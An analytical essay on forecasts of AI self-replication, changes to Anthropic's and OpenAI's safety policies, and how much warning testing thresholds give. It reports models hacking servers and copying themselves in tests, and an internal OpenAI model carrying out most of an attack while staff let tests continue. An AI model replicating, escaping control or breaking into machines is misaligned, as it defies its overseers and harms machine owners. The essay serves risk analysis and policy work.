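Canal's date is some months later than Zhou and Freeman's, and he allowed that Anthropic's staff might know more than he does. His date falls inside Amodei's window, but he was talking about small models copying themselves, a much smaller event than a takeover of the internet. Self-copying might lead to a takeover if a worm broke into data centers for more computing power. Anthropic raised that possibility, but The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that the company's experiments did not demonstrate it. A specialist named Watkins told Live Science that a model as powerful as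 Claude Mythos could not currently replicate because it needs too many resources, but this does not rule out replication by small models.

None of these people gave a probability, so their accuracy will be hard to judge later. Ji's answer is honest but fits any probability. A good forecasting question would specify an event, such as 1,000 copies of a model running for a month on machines whose owners never agreed to it, along with a deadline and a way to confirm the result. Forecasts of when general AI will arrive are no substitute, because replication requires much less. Qwen3.6-27B, which is nowhere near general AI, copied itself in Palisade's tests.

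The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has broader support than any of these individual views. But its February judgement on loss of control applied to the AI systems that existed then, so it doesn't contradict a forecast for 2027.

### Interests and track records

Amodei has a commercial interest in how people see AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him that competition for profit makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slowed down, Anthropic might keep its lead. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw some "vendor exaggeration" in the October post. Canal thought it more likely that AI companies are worried about one another's recklessness.

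Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, also proposed laws that would bind his own company. They would require risk assessments and testing, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The proposal isn't evidence that his date is right, but it is better evidence of his sincerity than a warning alone. Still, a leading company can usually afford such rules more easily than its smaller rivals.

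The specialists who responded to him also have commercial interests, but these don't predict which side they took. Madduluri and Jack Nelson of Ivanti, who warned that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", work for companies that sell security products, as do Dhamani and Greg Notch of Expel, who called the idea of a malicious swarm far-fetched.

Past forecasts have missed in both directions. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic's 2026 figure for its own code was 80%, so he was right about the trend but too early. The rogue replication scenario for *AI 2027* also looks too early, since it had about 100,000 rogue instances running by November 2026 and nobody has reported a self-sustaining population. But when researchers forecast the length of tasks that models could do without written reasoning, progress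 came years sooner than they expected. An error of a year in either direction is larger than Amodei's whole window, so his dates are a weak basis for deciding when to act.

### Replication in developers' safety rules

Developers' own rules have moved the other way, giving replication less weight as models got better at it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes this change at Anthropic and OpenAI. The record of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, largely confirms the paper's account of Anthropic.

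The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, set autonomous replication and adaptation as a threshold that would automatically trigger stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. In October 2024 the company turned the threshold into a checkpoint, which would lead only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that replication abilities "at the levels we initially considered" did not require ASL-3. It also added a threshold for AI that significantly speeds up AI development, because such progress might outpace the company's ability to evaluate the risks.

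The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objects that the 2024 policy mentioned replication only in a parenthetical note and omitted models copying themselves out of the company. The earlier policy aimed at containment, which covers both escape and theft, while the new one covered only security. The post acknowledges that the old ASL-3 rules hardly dealt with escape either, so less protection was lost in practice than the change in wording suggests.

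In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked, improve what had not, and make its decisions more transparent. The July version has four capability thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to produce known types of chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
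- being able to carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences in high-stakes settings, such as inside AI companies
- automating research or dramatically accelerating it

Replication is not among them, and the record of changes gives no specific reason for leaving it out. Anthropic also stopped listing the exact safeguards that future models would need, because it found such lists too rigid. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that a model is safe.

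Anthropic's 2024 reasoning was defensible at the time, and METR had a similar doubt about how much replication would add to the danger from rogue agents. But the reasoning applied to the levels of ability Anthropic was considering, and by 2026 models could break into a weak server, install a working copy and repeat the process. Anthropic also argues more generally that one company can't keep risk low by acting alone. This is particularly true of replication, since a worm can use any suitable open-weight model. A threshold for Claude would still have some value, because Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the tested models at installing someone else's model on a hacked machine.

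Two months after this version took effect, Amodei warned of a botnet that none of the version's four thresholds specifically covers. Anthropic can still assess that danger in its regular Risk Reports, because the thresholds are only the minimum those reports must cover.

OpenAI made a similar change, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. The second version of its Preparedness Framework moved replication from a tracked category to a research category, so a high score no longer delays a release. OpenAI uses research categories for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all its criteria for tracking. The paper describes the rules as they stood in May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack.

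### How much warning a threshold gives

A threshold is useful only if the developer can react before the danger arrives. Suppose danger begins at capability D, the developer's warning level is W, and capability doubles every T days. Getting from W to D takes T × log₂(D/W) days. In the worst case a model passes W just after a test, so the developer finds out a full test interval I later and then needs time R to respond. The warning comes early enough only if:

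I + R < T × log₂(D/W)

D must therefore be more than 2^((I+R)/T) times as high as W. The table shows this safety margin for a response time of 30 days. The first two doubling times are METR's slowest and fastest estimates for time horizons, and the third assumes that progress becomes about twice as fast as the fastest estimate.

| Doubling time of capability | Margin with a test every 90 days | Margin with a test every 180 days |
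|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 89 days | 2.5 times | 5.1 times |
| 45 days | 6.3 times | 25 times |

If replication on real networks became dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, a developer that tested every 180 days would need to raise the alarm at 19 hours in the slowest case and at about 1.5 hours in the fastest. Slowing AI progress, as Amodei proposes, would help by lengthening T.

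In 2024 Anthropic lengthened its test interval from three months to six, with earlier testing if effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware) grew fourfold. Testing every three months had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. Anthropic also dropped a sixfold buffer from its testing method and stopped specifying a margin, because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. Both reasons are sensible, but neither shortens the time needed to react.

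An example in the current policy shows how quickly such a margin can run out. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, a sixfold margin lasts nearly ten months. If progress becomes twice as fast, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and the margin lasts less than five months, shorter than a six-month test interval. Testing at every fourfold increase would automatically shorten the time between tests from about 7.6 months to 3.8.

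Testing each new model matters more than testing on fixed dates. If a developer had run Palisade's replication test every six months, beginning with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it would have measured a success rate of 6% in May and 16% in November. By the next test, in May 2026, a model that succeeded 81% of the time would already have been out for three months. If Anthropic judged such a model significantly more capable, its current rules would require it to publish a separate risk analysis at release, which would catch the jump.

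The rules are looser for models that only staff use. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis, starting when it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. An internal OpenAI model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, and the break-in lasted about two days.

Developers can gain time by setting the warning threshold very low. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic once used a threshold of 50% success on five tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. As in RepliBench, a task counted as solved if one attempt in ten worked, so a model could reach the threshold long before it was reliable. A threshold this low may also produce alarms that staff learn to ignore.

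Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more likely to give a late warning, because one way to meet it is for AI progress to reach double its normal rate. In the accelerating example from the model of AI improving AI, growth reaches twice its starting rate after 20.5 months, halfway to the 41-month point where the equation reaches infinity. Anthropic would act earlier if it predicted the doubling before observing it, but it admits that the threshold has been hard to define in practice.

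Once copies are spreading, all of these schedules are far too slow. A population that doubles every five days would grow about 260,000-fold between two tests 90 days apart if it had enough room. Periodic tests can therefore help only before release or escape, and after that defenders need continuous monitoring. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access could cut the delay in noticing a problem from months to days. But evaluators would also need a quick way to get a test stopped, since OpenAI's staff noticed the message board but let the tests continue.
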